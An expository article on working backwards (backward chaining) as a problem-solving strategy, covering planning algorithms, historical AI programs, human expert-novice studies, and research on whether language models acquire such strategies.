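# Working Backwards from the Goal: Planning Strategies and Whether AI Systems Acquire Them

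## What working backwards is and when it shortens a search

Working backwards, or backward chaining, means solving a problem by starting from the goal instead of the given facts. The solver asks what would have to hold just before the goal, then what would have to hold just before that, until they reach something already known. Theorem provers and planning programs use this method, and game theorists use a closely related one called backward induction. Most people have worked backwards to decide when to leave the house for a train.

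Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now solve many mathematical and planning problems, and researchers have begun to ask whether these models also learn to work backwards, and from which part of their training. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,598 papers on LLM reasoning and found that 46% examined sequential, step-by-step organisation, while only 9% studied backward chaining, or working backwards from a goal.

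### Problems, plans and the names of the strategies

A planning problem consists of the possible states of the world, actions that each change one state into another, a start state, and a goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In *Thinking Forward and Backward*, Ren, Ichter and Majumdar (2024) add a maximum number of steps and a verifier, a procedure that decides whether a proposed plan gets from the start to the goal.

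artint.info's *Regression Planning*, a chapter of an online AI textbook, has a convenient example in an office robot that fetches coffee. The state records where the robot is, whether it is holding coffee, and whether a man called Sam still wants some. The robot can move between neighbouring rooms, pick up coffee (only in the coffee shop) and deliver it (only in the office). Suppose it starts in the lab with nothing in hand, and the goal is that Sam no longer wants coffee.

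Forward chaining works from the given facts or the starting state towards the goal. From the lab, the robot could move to the office, then from the office to the coffee shop, and the search continues through the possible actions until it finds a state in which Sam no longer wants coffee. Backward chaining works from the goal to what must hold before it, and repeats this until it reaches known facts. Sam stops wanting coffee only if the robot delivers some, which requires the robot to be in the office with coffee. To arrive there with coffee, it must have been in a neighbouring room already holding it.

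There is an exact rule for the backward step. If *g* is the present subgoal and *a* the action that is to come last before it, the new subgoal is

preconditions(*a*) ∪ (*g* \ effects(*a*)),

that is, everything *a* requires, together with whatever part of *g* the action does not itself bring about. The action must achieve at least some of *g*, and it must not undo any of the rest. That last condition can settle the order of a plan. Let the goal be that Sam is satisfied *and* the robot is holding coffee. Delivery cannot come last, because it leaves the robot empty-handed, so the last action has to be picking up a coffee. A forward search would find this out only by trying.

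Planning researchers call forward search progression and backward search regression. The two differ in what a node represents, which in a forward search is a single state. *Duality in STRIPS planning* (2013) explains that in a backward search using the standard notation of preconditions and effects, each node is a subgoal, which stands for all the states that satisfy it. For example, the subgoal "in the office, holding coffee" covers both the state in which Sam wants coffee and the one in which he does not. One backward step can therefore handle many states at once, but it specifies less about each one.

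Several other strategies are easy to confuse with backward chaining. Subgoal setting means choosing an intermediate target and working on it before the final one, as when someone crossing a large building decides to find the lift first. Every backward step produces a subgoal, but subgoals can also come from elsewhere, such as general knowledge of buildings. In means-ends analysis, the solver compares the present state with the goal and chooses an action that reduces the difference. For example, a robot in the lab moves towards the shop because the coffee is there. Backtracking means giving up a failed approach and returning to an earlier choice, as a walker does at the end of a blind alley. Verification means checking a result or a step against the conditions of the problem, for instance by multiplying two factors to see whether they give the original number.

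These boundaries matter because much of the evidence about language models consists of counts of such strategies in the text that models write. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, give "To reach the target of 75, we need a number divisible by..." as a typical phrase of backward chaining, and "To solve this, we first need to..." as one of subgoal setting. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a paper on training a model to reason, gives more detailed instructions for sorting reasoning steps. They classify rewriting an expression as forward reasoning, and concluding from the goal what a variable must satisfy as backward chaining. They classify discovering a failure as verification, and only the change of course that follows it as backtracking. Even so, setting a subgoal is hard to distinguish from taking a backward step, since the two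 phrases from Gandhi and colleagues could easily occur in the same sentence. Any count that depends on this distinction deserves some caution.

### A number puzzle in both directions

Gandhi and colleagues use Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. One of their puzzles is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. We assume that each number must be used exactly once.

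Working forwards, the solver first picks two of the four numbers and an operation. There are six pairs, and each can be added, multiplied, or subtracted smaller from larger, which gives eighteen moves. The only division with a whole-number result is 30 ÷ 3, which makes nineteen. Three numbers then remain, with at least nine possible moves, and after that two numbers, with at least three. So there are at least 19 × 9 × 3 = 513 sequences. Many of them are the same calculation in a different order, but the search is still difficult because nothing about a first move shows whether it is worth pursuing. The right first move is 30 − 25 = 5, followed by 5 + 3 = 8 and 8 × 4 = 32. It looks no more promising than 25 + 4 = 29, which leads to 29 + 3 = 32 but fails verification because the 30 is left over.

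A solver working backwards starts from 32 and asks what the last operation could have been. If it was multiplication by one of the given numbers, that number must be 4, the only one that divides 32. The solver then has to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. If the last operation in making 8 was adding 3, the other two numbers must make 5, and 30 − 25 does. This step uses only given numbers, so the search ends with the solution (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

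The backward route also involves choices. The last operation might have been an addition, with 32 = 28 + 4, and the solver would then have looked for a way to make 28 from 25, 30 and 3. There is none, so the solver would have had to backtrack. If all intermediate results are positive whole numbers, there are thirteen ways to bring in one of the four numbers last, and a few more final steps that join two pairs. Thirteen is not far below the nineteen possible first steps forward. Most of the saving comes from divisibility, because the target rules out nearly every final multiplication at a glance, while the starting numbers rule out almost nothing.

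The advantage is larger where every step has exactly one inverse. Someone thinks of a number, multiplies it by 3, adds 4 and gets 19. Subtracting 4 and then dividing by 3 gives the original number, 5, without any search, whereas a forward solver has to carry an unknown *x* through the calculation or guess. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) calls puzzles of this type inversion problems and compares them with evaluation problems, in which the input is known, the result is wanted, and forward reasoning is the natural method.

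### What a search costs

The branching factor is the number of options at each step of a search. With *b* options at every step, there are *b* sequences after one step, *b*² after two, and about *b*^*d* after *d* steps. A backward search has a different branching factor, *c*, which is the number of ways to reach the current subgoal in one step, so it examines about *c*^*d* sequences. A search from both ends at once has to go only halfway from each end, so it examines about *b*^(*d*/2) + *c*^(*d*/2) sequences.

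If *b* = 10, *c* = 2 and *d* = 6, a forward search covers 10⁶, or a million, sequences. A backward search covers 2⁶ = 64, and a search from both ends covers 10³ + 2³ = 1,008. The table compares this case with two others, also with six steps.

| | *b* = 10, *c* = 2 | *b* = 10, *c* = 10 | *b* = 2, *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 64 |
| Backwards | 64 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
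| From both ends | 1,008 | 2,000 | 1,008 |

When the two branching factors differ widely, meeting in the middle is worse than searching only in the direction with the smaller factor, because the half with the larger factor alone expands a thousand nodes. Meeting in the middle is mainly useful when the factors are about equal, the case that artint.info's *Search Refinements*, another chapter of the same textbook, works out. The two searches also have to meet. If each follows a single path at a time, they will probably miss each other, so at least one has to keep its whole frontier in memory. The gain is even less certain when the search relies on heuristics, which estimate the remaining distance. *Bidirectional Heuristic Search Reconsidered* cites Nilsson's 1980 conjecture that a two-ended search may then expand twice as many nodes as a one-ended search.

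Subgoals also reduce search by splitting one long problem into several short ones. To get from a room on one floor to a room on another, a planner can fix two intermediate points, the lift on each level, and solve three short problems. If each takes two steps, with ten options at each step, the planner has 3 × 10² = 300 sequences to check, instead of the million in a single six-step search. A badly chosen subgoal can make the problem harder or even impossible, and a good one does not guarantee the shortest path.

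The general principle is to search in the direction with the smaller branching factor. Ren and colleagues describe a case that favors working backwards, in which a robot's destination is a bedroom at the end of a long, narrow hallway. There is only one way back from the bedroom, along the hallway, while the possible routes from the starting point multiply quickly. They suggest that mathematical proof is often similar, because many steps could open a proof but the final ones tend to be closely related to the theorem. If the hallway were next to the robot's starting point instead, searching forward would have the advantage.

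*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) reports a general belief that backward methods are more effective in practice, because far more actions are possible in a given state than could have led into it. The belief has clear exceptions. One is when a great many states satisfy the goal. A chess player can recognise checkmate immediately, but there are far too many checkmated positions to list and work back from. Another is when many actions or earlier states could lead to the goal. The backward step in the puzzle was manageable only because the list of given numbers was short. If any two numbers could have been added to make 32, the step would have had endless answers. In some problems, a program also has no way to generate the states that could come before a given one.

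Backward search can also spend a long time on subgoals that can never be satisfied, such as one that requires an object to be in two places, because the impossibility is often only implicit in the description of the actions. Forward search avoids this problem because it only considers states reachable from the start. This may be part of why backward planning programs have a mixed record. *Width-Based Backward Search*, a thesis that adapted three families of forward planner to search backward, found the backward versions uncompetitive overall, although they did better in some of the domains used in international planning competitions. Its experiments on reversed problems went well when the goal was a single condition but became difficult when the goal combined several. Poole and Mackworth (2010), in lecture slides on planning, say that the choice of direction depends on the quality of the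 available heuristics as well as on the branching factor. That seems right, so a small *c* is a good reason to try working backwards but doesn't guarantee that it will be faster.

### The star graph

For experiments it helps to have a problem in which the backward direction is plainly the better one. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed one under the name of path-star graph, and Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, use a version with two adjustable numbers. From a source node run *k* branches, each a simple chain of *m* further nodes. The end of one branch is the target. The task in Xu and colleagues' version is to name the first node on the way from the source to the target. With *k* = 3 and *m* = 3 the graph has ten nodes:

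```
source → A1 → A2 → A3
source → B1 → B2 → B3   (target)
source → C1 → C2 → C3
```

The right answer is B1, which is easy to see in the diagram. The solver instead receives a shuffled list of the nine connections, with the nodes numbered arbitrarily so the labels don't show which branch a node belongs to.

A solver working forwards from the source must choose between A1, B1 and C1. The branches have the same length and shape, so without looking ahead it has a one-in-three chance of choosing correctly. To do better, it must follow the branches outwards, either in parallel or one after another, which can take up to *k* × *m* = 9 steps. A solver working backwards from B3 has no choices to make, because every node except the source has exactly one predecessor. It goes from B3 to B2, then to B1, then to the source. The backward branching factor is 1, so there is only 1³ = 1 path to follow. With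 a hundred branches, a blind forward guess would be right one time in a hundred, while the backward trace would still take three steps.

The smallest interesting length is *m* = 3, because with *m* = 2 the answer is the node next to the target, which a solver can look up in the list without planning. The backward trace is a very pure form of backward chaining. Xu and colleagues call it a "backtracking strategy", which is an unfortunate term because the trace never abandons a path or returns to an earlier choice.

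### How a language model writes and learns

The star graph is awkward for a language model because of the order in which the model produces text. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This is next-token prediction, and by the chain rule the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. A single run of the network, which produces one token, is called a forward pass (the term is unrelated to forward chaining). Most current models are transformers, networks with many layers and a mechanism called attention that gives more weight to the relevant parts of the input (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A model that has to name the first node immediately must do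 the whole backward trace inside one forward pass, and this unwritten planning is called latent planning. Alternatively, the model can write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before its answer. Each written step becomes input for the next pass, so the model can write B3, then B2, then B1, and use that text to find the answer. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought before answering.

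Training comes in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the network's connections after each error. Each prediction is based on the true preceding text, never on the model's own guesses, which matters for later experiments on star graphs. Supervised fine-tuning continues in the same way on chosen examples, each a question *x* with a worked answer *y*. In the notation of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, it maximises the sum of log π(*y* | *x*), where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to that answer. Whoever picks the examples therefore also picks the strategies they demonstrate. Outcome-based reinforcement learning uses no worked answers. The model makes its own attempts at each question, an automatic check gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything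 else, and training raises the average reward. A backward solution can therefore earn a reward only if the model happens to write one and its final answer is correct. To make that more likely, researchers sometimes first fine-tune the model briefly on examples of the desired behaviour, a step known as priming. Its effects on number puzzles are among the main evidence on where strategies come from.

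## How people and earlier AI programs have used it

Pappus of Alexandria, a fourth-century Greek mathematician, described working backwards, which he called analysis, and teachers still teach it in much the same form. In *Problem Solving*, a set of course notes from Old Dominion University, students first assume they already have what they are looking for, then work back from it to the data or to a problem that is easy to solve.

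Greek geometers then reversed the steps to get a proof, which they called synthesis. Suppose we want to show that the average of two positive numbers, (*a* + *b*)/2, is never less than √(*ab*). This would follow from *a* + *b* − 2√(*ab*) ≥ 0. The left-hand side equals (√*a* − √*b*)², which cannot be negative because it is a square. The written proof starts with the square and ends with the average. Someone who reads only the proof can't tell that its author worked backwards, and may well wonder where the square came from.

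George Pólya, a Hungarian-born mathematician, gave "Working backwards" its own entry in *How to Solve It* (1945), his guide to solving mathematical problems. His example is a puzzle about bringing exactly six quarts of water from a river using two unmarked pails that hold four and nine quarts. Most people start by pouring, but when they get five quarts or one quart, they can't tell whether that amount is a step towards six. A web essay by chrisman, *Pouring water into cups*, points out that such a puzzle already gives the final state, and that the unknown is how to get there.

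Suppose the large pail contains six quarts. It could have been full just before the solver poured three quarts from it into the small pail. The small pail has room for exactly three quarts only when it already contains one, so the new problem is to get one quart. This is easy, because 9 − 4 − 4 = 1. The solver then has to carry out the plan in forward order, which Educative's *Carrying Out the Plan*, a lesson in an online course, treats as a separate stage. They fill the large pail, use it to fill the small pail twice (emptying the small pail each time), and pour the last quart into the small pail. Then they refill the large pail and use it to top up the small one, which leaves six quarts in the large pail. This takes eight actions.

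Even in this problem there is more than one way to work backwards, because six is also two plus four. A solver who chooses this way must get two quarts into the large pail before adding four from the small one. This works, but the whole plan then takes sixteen actions.

### From the General Problem Solver to Prolog

In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, a program meant for any problem that a user could state as objects and operations on them. It used means-ends analysis. The program had a table that linked each type of difference to the operations that could reduce it, and it repeated a short cycle:

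1. Compare the present state with the goal and pick the most important difference.
2. Look up an operation that reduces this difference.
3. If the operation is possible now, apply it and return to step 1.
4. If it isn't possible, make its missing conditions a new goal and start the cycle again for that goal.

It could solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. In a version with two discs, both start on the left peg and must end up on the right. The most important difference is the position of the large disc. It can't move while the small disc is on top of it, so moving the small disc becomes a goal. The right peg also has to be free, so the small disc goes to the middle. The large disc then moves to the right, and a new comparison shows that only the small disc is still out of place.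 Means-ends analysis works in both directions, because step 4 of the cycle is a backward step, while step 3 changes the present state and so moves forwards.

In realistic problems, the number of possible combinations soon became too large for the program to handle. *Expertise in Problem Solving* (Chi, Glaser and Rees, 1981) describes how AI researchers moved from general search techniques towards large stores of knowledge about particular subjects.

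MYCIN was one of the best-known programs of this second type. Researchers at Stanford University built it in the 1970s to diagnose bacterial infections, and wrote its knowledge as several hundred if-then rules. One rule concluded, with moderate confidence, that an organism was a staphylococcus if it was gram-positive (a result of a staining test), spherical and grew in clumps. To identify an organism, MYCIN collected the rules that drew conclusions about identity and checked their conditions. If it could not yet settle a condition, it looked for other rules with conclusions about that condition, and if there were none, it asked the doctor. Working back from the diagnosis kept the questions relevant, since the program asked about an organism's shape only when a rule under consideration depended on it. It also made the questions easy to explain, because the program could answer a doctor's "why?"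 by displaying the rule it was trying to apply.

Prolog, a programming language from the same decade, made backward chaining the normal way to run a program. The programmer writes facts and rules, and the user enters a query for Prolog to prove. In this small example, the first line means that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z:

```
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
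parent(ann, bob).
parent(ann, cat).
parent(cat, dan).
```

Suppose the query is whether Ann is a grandparent of Dan. Prolog finds a rule with a matching conclusion and replaces the query with the rule's two conditions: Ann must be a parent of some Y, and Y must be a parent of Dan. The first matching fact makes Y Bob, but no fact makes Bob a parent of Dan, so Prolog goes back and tries Cat, and the last fact completes the proof. The program needs both backward chaining, to reduce the query to conditions, and backtracking, to replace Bob with Cat.

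A forward-chaining system with the same rules would start from the facts and derive every grandparent it could, whether or not a query needed them. Prolog avoids that work, but the order of a rule's conditions can make it loop forever. If a programmer defines "X is an ancestor of Z" by the conditions "X is an ancestor of Y" and "Y is a parent of Z", in that order, the first condition is another ancestor query, so Prolog applies the same rule again.

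### Planning with blocks

A regression planner applies the same idea to actions. As in the coffee example, it takes a possible last action, removes from the goal whatever the action achieves, and adds the action's preconditions. A standard test uses three blocks. At the start, C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The planner can move a block from the table onto another block, or from another block to the table. A block can move only if it is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it, and it can go onto another block only if that block is also clear.

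The last action can't be putting B on C. That would require B to be clear, while the goal also requires A to be on top of it. The last action could be putting A on B, and the planner can continue from there:

| Step back | Action | What must hold before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put A on B | B on C; A on the table; A and B clear |
| 2 | Put B on C | A and B on the table; A, B and C clear |
| 3 | Move C from A to the table | C on A; A and B on the table; B and C clear |

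Everything in the last row is true at the start, so the search can stop. Reading the rows from bottom to top gives the plan: move C to the table, put B on C, then put A on B.

The example is famous because a simpler planner, which handles the two parts of the goal one after the other, has trouble with it. If the planner starts with A on B, it clears A and puts it on B, but then has to take it off again to put B on C. If it starts with B on C, it puts B there while C is still on A, and then has to remove both blocks to reach A. Regression avoids this problem by carrying the whole goal back through every action.

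### Forward search with the goal in view

From about 2000 on, many of the most successful planners nevertheless searched forwards. Two influential examples were HSP, by Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner, and FF (for "Fast-Forward"), by Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel. They were effective because they used a better heuristic, which they computed automatically from the description of the problem. To estimate the distance from a state to the goal, FF solves an easier version of the problem, in which actions never undo anything, and counts the actions in the resulting plan. In the easier version, for example, a clear block stays clear even after another block is placed on it.

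In the blocks example there are just two possible first moves. After moving C to the table, the easier problem takes two more actions: B onto C and A onto B. After putting B on C, it takes three more: B to the table, C to the table, and A onto B. The real number is four, because B has to be put back on C, but in the easier problem nothing is ever undone, so B still counts as being on C. The planner therefore correctly moves C to the table, using the goal to choose its first move while searching only forwards.

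Forward search also never meets impossible subgoals such as "A on B, and B clear", which a regression planner may keep expanding. Bonet and Geffner tried a backward version of HSP that computed its heuristic values only once, from the start state, while the forward version had to recompute them for every new state. The backward version could therefore examine states much faster, but impossible subgoals were a problem, and the forward version was more reliable.

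Even FF uses both directions. It searches forwards through real states, but its estimate comes from a plan for the easier problem. To find that plan, it first works forwards to find which facts it can reach, then backwards from the goal to pick out the actions it needs.

Chess programs had already divided the work in a similar way. A player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, and the most successful programs around 1980 searched forwards through as many continuations as they could. Wilkins wrote PARADISE in 1980 for positions where one side can win material, and gave it around 200 rules about patterns on the board. As Chi and colleagues describe it, PARADISE used these rules to form a plan, such as attacking a piece, and to expand the plan into subgoals, such as making a square safe. It dropped any plan with a subgoal it could not achieve, then ran a small forward search to check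 whether the remaining plans worked.

With such programs, a planner could choose actions because of the goal without searching backwards from it. Someone who watches only a forward planner's moves could easily conclude that it had worked backwards, because the moves head for the goal.

### Novices and experts in physics

Psychologists used the same ideas to study people. The best-known study, *Expert and Novice Performance in Solving Physics Problems* (Larkin, McDermott and colleagues, 1980), compared experienced physicists with beginners on textbook mechanics problems. It found that novices worked backwards from the unknown quantity, while experts worked forwards from the given ones. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers tested their explanations of how people solved the problems by building computer simulations and checking whether these used equations in the same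 order as the participants.

Hambrick (1998), in a summary of the study, illustrates the difference with a problem from a textbook by the psychologist John Anderson. A block slides from rest down a slope of length *l* at an angle *θ*, with a coefficient of friction *μ*, and the task is to find its speed *v* at the bottom. A novice looks for an equation that contains *v*, such as *v*² = 2*al*. The acceleration *a* is unknown, so the novice then looks for an equation that contains *a*, which leads to the forces on the block. An expert sees a block on a slope and immediately calculates *a* = *g*(sin *θ* − *μ* cos *θ*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Substituting this into the equation for *v* gives *v* = √(2*gl*(sin *θ* − *μ* cos *θ*)). Both use the same physics, but the expert doesn't have to work out which quantity to find next. Experts also tend to mention only the resulting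 quantity, without the equation that gave it.

The simulations reproduced these orders with simple rules. *Models of Competence in Solving Physics Problems*, a companion paper from the same year, describes one model for each group. The expert model picks an equation with only one unknown quantity, marks that quantity as known, and repeats this until it reaches the answer. The novice model picks an equation that contains the wanted quantity, and if another quantity in it is unknown, that one becomes the new target. If several equations fit the known quantities, the expert model uses details of the problem to choose. For instance, when the acceleration and time are known, it calculates a distance if something falls or rolls from rest, and a speed otherwise.

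Chi and colleagues found it counter-intuitive that the novices had the more goal-directed method. They suggested that experts have ready-made routines for simple problems and know that direct calculation will lead to the answer, so they do not need to plan. On harder problems, the experts switched from the simple forward method to a sophisticated form of means-ends analysis.

Another model, ABLE, shows how practice could turn working backwards into working forwards. Like a novice, it starts by working backwards. Whenever it uses an equation successfully, it stores a new rule that applies the equation directly. For example, after using *v* = *v*₀ + *at* to find *a*, it stores a rule to calculate *a* whenever *v*, *v*₀ and *t* are known. After enough problems, it mostly uses these rules and so works forwards. Learning each rule from a single success is unrealistic, as Chi and colleagues note,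 but the general idea is plausible.

In *Learning Through Growth of Skill In Mental Modeling*, Larkin and Simon (1981) applied a later version to problems about liquids in a U-shaped tube. The untrained model went through nine cycles of rules to make one inference about pressure, and five of these only matched parts of the textbook principle to parts of the problem. With practice it merged such steps, until it could recognise the situation and write down the pressure using a single rule. Larkin and Simon thought that learners might acquire rules like this by studying worked examples, if they worked out the reason for each line.

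### The mental cost of means-ends analysis

Working backwards can also get in the way of learning. Sweller (1988), in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving*, argued that experts differ from novices mainly in their stock of schemas, or memories of types of problem together with the moves that suit them. Means-ends analysis uses so much mental capacity that little remains for acquiring schemas. A novice has to keep track of the present state, the goal, the difference between them and any unfinished subgoals, and may find the answer without noticing what type of problem it was. Sweller supported the argument with an experiment and a computer model. In the model, means-ends analysis placed a larger load on working memory than a method with no particular target, in which the solver calculates whatever the known quantities allow.

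Paas and Van Merriënboer (1994) describe the same difficulty in terms of attention. While novices search for differences and operations that reduce them, they can't attend to the states they have already passed through and the moves associated with those states, which is what they need to learn. Paas and Van Merriënboer call means-ends analysis a "weak method", a common term for a method that works on many kinds of problem because it uses little knowledge about any of them.

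### Limits of the expert-novice contrast

The contrast between novices and experts is less clear than it first appeared. Some early evidence came from very few people. Simon and Simon's 1978 study, which introduced the two strategies that later models developed, had one expert and one novice. Researchers also meant different things by "novice". Some recruited people with an hour or two of training, and others recruited students who had completed a college course.

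Scanlon and O'Shea, in *How novices solve physics problems*, recorded the voices and pen strokes of seven first-year students at the Open University, a British university for adults, who had just completed three weeks of mechanics. None of them worked backwards. Most began by writing down the equations they knew, and the weaker ones confused speed with acceleration and treated the quantities in a problem as almost interchangeable. Scanlon and O'Shea concluded that these students had no real goals and were often only pretending to look for a solution. This study is also small, but it suggests that to work backwards in physics, a person must at least recognise which equations contain the unknown and understand what the problem asks for.

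The direction in which people reason also depends on the subject. Trafton and Reiser studied beginners learning the programming language LISP, and cite earlier work suggesting that such beginners tend to reason forwards, from the input data towards the goal. Beginners in physics usually reason backwards. This may be because a LISP beginner can try an operation on the data and see the result, while in physics an equation that contains the unknown is a natural place to start.

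Means-ends analysis is not only for beginners. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, treats Newell and Simon's account of it as a general description of how human thinking is organised, but adds that the account needs a way to explain improvement with practice. Records of people thinking aloud are incomplete, and experts leave out more than novices do. An expert who reports only forward steps may have recognised the problem immediately, or may have briefly worked backwards without mentioning it. The same uncertainty affects studies that compare such records with the written reasoning of language models.

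Whether solvers work backwards is therefore a poor guide to how skilled they are. The weakest students in Scanlon and O'Shea's study could not do it, ordinary novices often relied on it, and experts did without it on routine problems but returned to goal-directed planning on hard ones. It is most useful on problems that the solver understands but has no ready routine for. A purely forward solution to a familiar problem is weak evidence of whether the solver, human or machine, could work backwards. An unfamiliar problem with a small backward branching factor is a much better test.

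## The main views on whether AI systems acquire such strategies

Researchers disagree about whether language models have acquired strategies such as working backwards, and about what would count as having acquired one. Some think that current models already have these strategies and differ from people mainly in when they use them. Others focus on where strategies come from. Some of them hold that a model can only use strategies its training examples contained, while others hold that training on final answers can produce strategies nobody demonstrated. Sceptics doubt that a strategy in a model's written reasoning is good evidence that the model is really using it. Most of these researchers write about reasoning in general and treat working backwards as one case among many.

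### Models have the strategies but use them differently

Li and colleagues ask why language models fail at tasks as simple as multiplication when they can prove that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, break down in some cases. They argue that models have the parts of good reasoning but are weak at meta-reasoning, which means monitoring and controlling their own reasoning. They list 28 "cognitive elements" from research on human thinking, including backward chaining, verification and backtracking, and find nearly all of them in the written reasoning of current models.

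Their example of good control is a child building a Lego spaceship, who chains backwards to plan, chains forwards to build, and backtracks when a wing fails. Each operation helps only at the right moment. Models, by contrast, tend to start constructing a solution before identifying which features of the problem matter, and check their work less when the problem has no verifiable answer.

The best argument for this view is that stronger models solve more problems when they are told how to order their reasoning. Li and colleagues wrote instructions based on the typical order of elements in successful reasoning and placed them before problems that each model had already tried. Each model had solved half of its problems on the earlier attempt. With the instructions, the stronger models answered more problems correctly, especially those with unclear goals and no fixed method. They had no further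 training, which suggests that they already had the abilities and weren't using them. Weaker models did worse with the same instructions, perhaps because following a plan while solving a problem is demanding.

That conclusion is slightly hasty. The instructions also explained how to carry out each element on that type of problem, so they may have supplied part of what the model lacked. And because they covered a whole sequence of elements, the improvement doesn't show that a model can work backwards when a problem requires it.

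### The training examples set the repertoire

Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead ask how a model acquires a strategy. They argue that reinforcement learning teaches a model which of its existing strategies suits which problem (strategy selection) and how to carry out an existing strategy more reliably on harder problems (strategy improvement). In their arithmetic experiments with a small language model, neither process produced a strategy that was missing from the earlier examples.

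This is plausible because training can reward a backward solution only if the model writes one. Suppose a model writes a backward solution in one of every twenty attempts and makes eight attempts at each question. The chance that at least one of the eight works backwards is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, so training soon has backward solutions to reward. If the model writes one in every ten thousand attempts, the chance falls to about 0.08%, or one question in 1,250.

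On this view, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give successful answers that it could already write, which is called sharpening. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, as evidence for this view. Li and colleagues cite the same paper for a drawback of the process: the model becomes more accurate but produces a narrower range of solutions.

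Strategy selection would also explain why the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 began to backtrack more often and write "aha" in its reasoning during reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that a strategy can become more common because it suits many of the training problems. They add that other researchers found "aha" moments in models before any reinforcement learning. So a model that works backwards more often after this training may only be making more use of an ability it already had.

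### Rewards for correct answers can produce new strategies

The strongest argument on the other side is a mathematical proof. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a task with two separate chains of nodes. The model receives a starting node and all the connections in an arbitrary order, and has to name the last node in the starting node's chain. It may write other nodes first, but the reward depends only on the final node it writes.

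They prove that this training can lead a very simple transformer to follow the chain one node at a time, although no example demonstrated this method. The reward doesn't require it either, since a model that wandered back and forth along the correct chain would eventually reach the correct end and earn the same reward.

The result depends on having enough training problems that start near the end of a chain, where a single correct step earns the reward. From a distant start, one correct step hardly changes the chance of finishing at the right node. With enough of the easier problems, the model learns the method in a reasonable time and can apply it to longer chains than it has seen, but without them it learns almost nothing, even if training time grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

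This is a limited counterexample to the idea that every strategy needs a demonstration. The proof covers a one-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention, and the transformer learns forward chaining. Ran-Milo and colleagues also describe the training as amplifying a slight competence that the model has from the beginning.

Other defenders of this view work with language models. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows, according to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine simple skills it already has. Working backwards is itself a combination of simpler skills, so if this holds generally, a model that can subtract and divide might learn to solve "multiply by 3, add 4, get 19" backwards without ever seeing a backward solution. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found instead that their model improved at combining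 problems only if its earlier examples had included some combinations, and they acknowledge the conflict.

They also concede that new reasoning abilities do appear to emerge when reinforcement learning continues for an unusually long time on challenging problems, as in *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025). They call how this happens perhaps the most important question their work leaves open.

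### Text that looks like a strategy is weak evidence of one

All of this assumes that a model's written reasoning shows which strategy it used. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reject that assumption. They prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens" to "reasoning" or "thinking", and they criticise researchers, including Gandhi and colleagues, for attributing behaviours such as backtracking and verification to models based on the text the models write. They ask whether a reader could follow the logic from the problem and the intermediate tokens to the answer.

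Skeptics give two reasons. First, models learn from human writing, so they may reproduce the phrases of a person solving a problem without doing what the phrases describe. Second, outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, so a model is free to write anything before it.

The long, informal text of a model like DeepSeek-R1 is very hard to check, so the group trained transformers to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm called A* had explored it, and the path that A* found. Because A* follows exact rules, the researchers could check whether the records the models wrote were valid. The validity of a record was only loosely related to whether the path was correct, especially in mazes unlike those in training.

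They then trained other models on swapped records, pairing each maze with the record of a search through a different maze. These models found correct paths at least as often as before. Accuracy fell only when the training set mixed correct and swapped records. The group concluded that a consistent pattern in the text may matter more than what the text means. Reinforcement learning made the models trained on swapped records even more accurate, but the records they wrote remained almost entirely invalid.

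*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a similar gap in models trained on grade-school mathematics problems with written solutions. Invalid reasoning accompanied 0.5% of correct answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23. The paper also questions an earlier claim about planning. These models often calculate only the quantities that the question needs, as a solver would after working back from the question. However, the solutions in their training data also left out everything unnecessary, so the models could have learned the habit by imitation. Even so, training on valid solutions improved accuracy on unfamiliar problems, which suggests that the content of the text matters at least sometimes.

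What do intermediate tokens do, if they don't record reasoning? Kambhampati and colleagues offer a speculative answer, which is that they work like a useful addition to the prompt. For a task *T* there may be some text *A* such that

P(the model solves *T*, given *T* + *A*) > P(the model solves *T*, given *T* alone),

and training teaches the model to write such an *A* for itself. Nothing in the formula requires *A* to make sense to a person.

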